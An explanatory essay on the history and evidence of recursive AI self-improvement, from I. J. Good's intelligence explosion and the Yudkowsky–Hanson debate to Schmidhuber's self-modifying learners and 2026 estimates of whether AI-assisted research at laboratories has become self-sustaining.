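I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again. He also argued for building such a machine early, opening the paper with the claim that human survival depends on it.

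The first steps of Good's argument follow from the definition, but the last does not. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. If each gain were 10%, the hundredth successor would be nearly 14,000 times as good as the first. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before.

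The philosopher David Chalmers explicitly stated the missing premise in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Economists have good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen automatically. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. But this evidence comes from human researchers, whose abilities do not rise with each discovery. An AI that becomes a better researcher might make up for the greater difficulty, though whether it would is an empirical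 question.

### Seed AI and the debate of 2008

Good's machine has to surpass people at everything before the explosion starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed starting with a weaker system, which he called a seed AI. In a 2007 book chapter, he described it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only once the system had acquired considerable understanding and general intelligence, not from self-modification alone.

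Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" through his writings of 2001 and 2008, and think he may have coined it. The idea of recursion was already in the 1997 paper from Lugano, where Schmidhuber and colleagues define incremental self-improvement in terms of speed-ups, particularly "those leading to 'better' future self-modifications, recursively". Their learner could modify itself but had very little of what Yudkowsky meant by self-understanding. It could read its own probabilities but had no description of what its programs were for.

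In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because each improvement to its own design would help it find the next. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations that firms buy, copy and combine, which would make it hard for one system to get so far ahead. Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. In an article from the same year, he suggested that the world economy, then doubling in about 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month. They disagreed mainly about whether such growth would happen inside one system or across an economy.

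Yudkowsky and Hanson both drew on Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but that it had stalled because its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes. He did not count this against seed AI, since Eurisko had started with nothing like human intelligence. Hanson stressed Lenat's own conclusion from the program, that machines learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, an enormous collection of everyday knowledge that people entered by hand.

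Eurisko is weak evidence for either side. It stalled, and much of what it achieved before that was due to Lenat's help and his redesign of its language, which fits Hanson's view that improvement depends on outside resources. But a program that stalls at a low level of ability cannot show whether a much more capable one would stall too.

### Whether the two literatures met

Good wrote three decades before the Lugano experiments. Yudkowsky still thought highly of Eurisko in 2008, which suggests that he either did not know about the self-modifying learners of the 1990s or did not consider them more sophisticated. He could easily have come across them, since his chapter on seed AI appeared in the same book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, as Schmidhuber's chapter on the Gödel machine.

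Recent guides to the forecast show no sign of the earlier work. Cunningham collects definitions from some thirty publications between 1965 and 2026, none of them by Schmidhuber. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson, but not the work on incremental self-improvement or the Gödel machine. These omissions are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky or Hanson had read in 2008, but they do suggest that the forecast developed without drawing much on the experiments. Schmidhuber did cite Good.

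### What "acceleration" meant in 1997

The 1990s work modestly supports Good's argument by showing that a program can keep changing the method it uses to change itself, with the changes evaluated by a fixed criterion, and perform better than it did at the start. This was worth establishing because Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own control loop had always ended in bugs.

Schmidhuber and colleagues offer no law for how fast self-improvement proceeds, writing that "no reasonable statements can be made about improvement speed". They planned to plug a variety of well-known learning algorithms into the success-story algorithm (SSA) and let it pick and combine the best ones for each problem, which is far from a forecast of superintelligence.

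The paper repeatedly uses the word "acceleration", which can be confusing because it means only that reward has come faster since a change than before it. The forecast of an intelligence explosion requires much more than this. The table shows three imaginary learners, each with surviving changes at the start of its second, third and fourth periods.

| Reward in four equal periods | Growth from one period to the next | Meets the success-story criterion | Growth speeds up |
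|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 50%, 17%, 7% | Yes | No |
| 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 20%, 20%, 20% | Yes | No |
| 10, 12, 15.6, 23.4 | 20%, 30%, 50% | Yes | Yes |

SSA does not distinguish between these learners. If the first learner continues in the same way, its reward will never reach 20, but SSA counts each of its changes as the start of an acceleration.

The 1994 learner resembled the first row. Despite its occasional bursts, its mean reward in the 30-variable task rose by 9.1 points in the first 10 million steps and by only 4.4 in the last 600 million. This is poor evidence against an explosion, because the task had a maximum score of 30 and no self-modification could have raised it. A test of Good's argument would need a task that has no maximum score and in which getting better at the task also makes the learner better at improving itself.

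### Schmidhuber's own forecasts

Schmidhuber has also predicted a runaway, but he based its date on the spacing of past historical events, not on his learners. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), he lists turning points in history and argues that the time between them keeps halving. Counting in lifetimes of 80 years, he places the start of agriculture about 128 lifetimes before the end of the series, the first civilisations with writing about 64 lifetimes before it, and modern post-war society one lifetime before it. Intervals that keep halving add up to a finite time, so the series has an end, which he puts around 2040.

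In his entry for an eighth of a lifetime before the end, which he links to the hundredth anniversary of Gödel's theorem in 2031, he asks whether practical Gödel machines will "start a runaway evolution of continually self-improving superminds". He is more definite about what he calls trivial predictions, which extend existing trends. He expected that by 2031 computers would be at least a million times faster than in 2006, and artificial problem solvers would outperform most people in many fields of commercial interest.

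Schmidhuber tells readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the end of the series, which may have led him to pick events that fit. He adds that people may remember recent history in more detail, giving the last decade about as much room in memory as the century before it. Any list of highlights would then seem to speed up towards the present.

These are serious objections, and he does not answer them. The pattern is also unrelated to how self-improving programs work, so experiments with them can neither support nor weaken it. The Gödel machine still has no full implementation, so a runaway by 2031 that depends on proofs looks unlikely. His broader prediction about commercially useful AI has held up much better.

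### When a laboratory improves itself

In the easy version of recursive self-improvement, an AI laboratory uses its current model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. Its staff decide what to adopt, and the laboratory then trains a new model. This improves the laboratory, which consists of people, chips, data, money and software, but leaves the old model unchanged.

Unlike a single learner, a laboratory can run many experiments at once and repeat them. It can also use the revenue from a better model to buy more chips and data, whereas the 1994 learner had to keep using the same computer however much reward it collected. But a laboratory also has more parts that can slow it down. If any essential step still depends on people, they limit how fast the whole process can go.

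Credit assignment is as hard in a laboratory as it was in the maze. The leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If progress speeds up after a company starts using AI systems as researchers, a rule like SSA would credit those systems, even though the cause might be the additional people and chips.

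Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because its meaning varies so much.

### The evidence of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this figure on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

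These two findings are compatible because the index measures who leads the work, while the forecast concerns how quickly it gets done. If Claude takes over a project that a person would have finished in the same time, the index rises, but progress speeds up only if that person does something else useful.

Figures on spending have the same limitation. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on AI per day in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies presumably would not spend this much on something useless, but spending is an input to research, and part of the rise may reflect a more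 expensive model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) discusses CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Reproducing a paper is easier than writing a worthwhile one. But the lead in choosing what to do next is significant, because many people had expected judgement to be the last advantage humans would lose.

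None of this shows directly whether the feedback amplifies itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the question with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of systems to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. In this model, a laboratory can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while the number is below 1. Anthropic did not find a doubling, which is therefore reassuring about the present pace but does not prove that the feedback is weak.

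### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate its strength from three quantities. In simplified form, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined measure of AI ability), and $c$ is how strongly better algorithms raise the index.

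They set $r$ to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest that $c$ is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The condition then holds if $e$ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4.

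With these numbers, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to about 0.56% more research effort, which eventually yields another 0.56% improvement. That yields a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So feedback well short of an explosion could still more than double the eventual effect of each discovery.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4% per point.

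Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change in the other direction. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 11 points, then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last five. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last five points would have brought more than 20% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is best read as a reason to doubt that such an acceleration had already begun, and it gives little guidance on whether one will begin later.

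### What could stop it

The most concrete obstacle is the work that AI does not speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them for writing code and half for everything else. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project still takes about 56 days, and even instant coding would only cut it to 50.

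AI researchers may also use up the easy discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches and then contribute less unless it can reach higher. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a piece of software uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use.

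Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already examined limits on computation that would restrict self-improving software. Practical limits may matter sooner for laboratories. New algorithms might help only when combined with more training compute, or companies might run short of good data or of chips for experiments.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result, but become useful much more slowly for work that is hard to check. Schmidhuber's group faced a small version of this problem because their learner could improve only at what its reward measured.

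These objections are good reasons to expect that an acceleration might fizzle out, but nobody has shown that any of them must stop it. METR says the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Much of the uncertainty is about how better models affect research productivity. Companies could measure this by giving randomly chosen teams a newer model and comparing their progress with that of the other teams.
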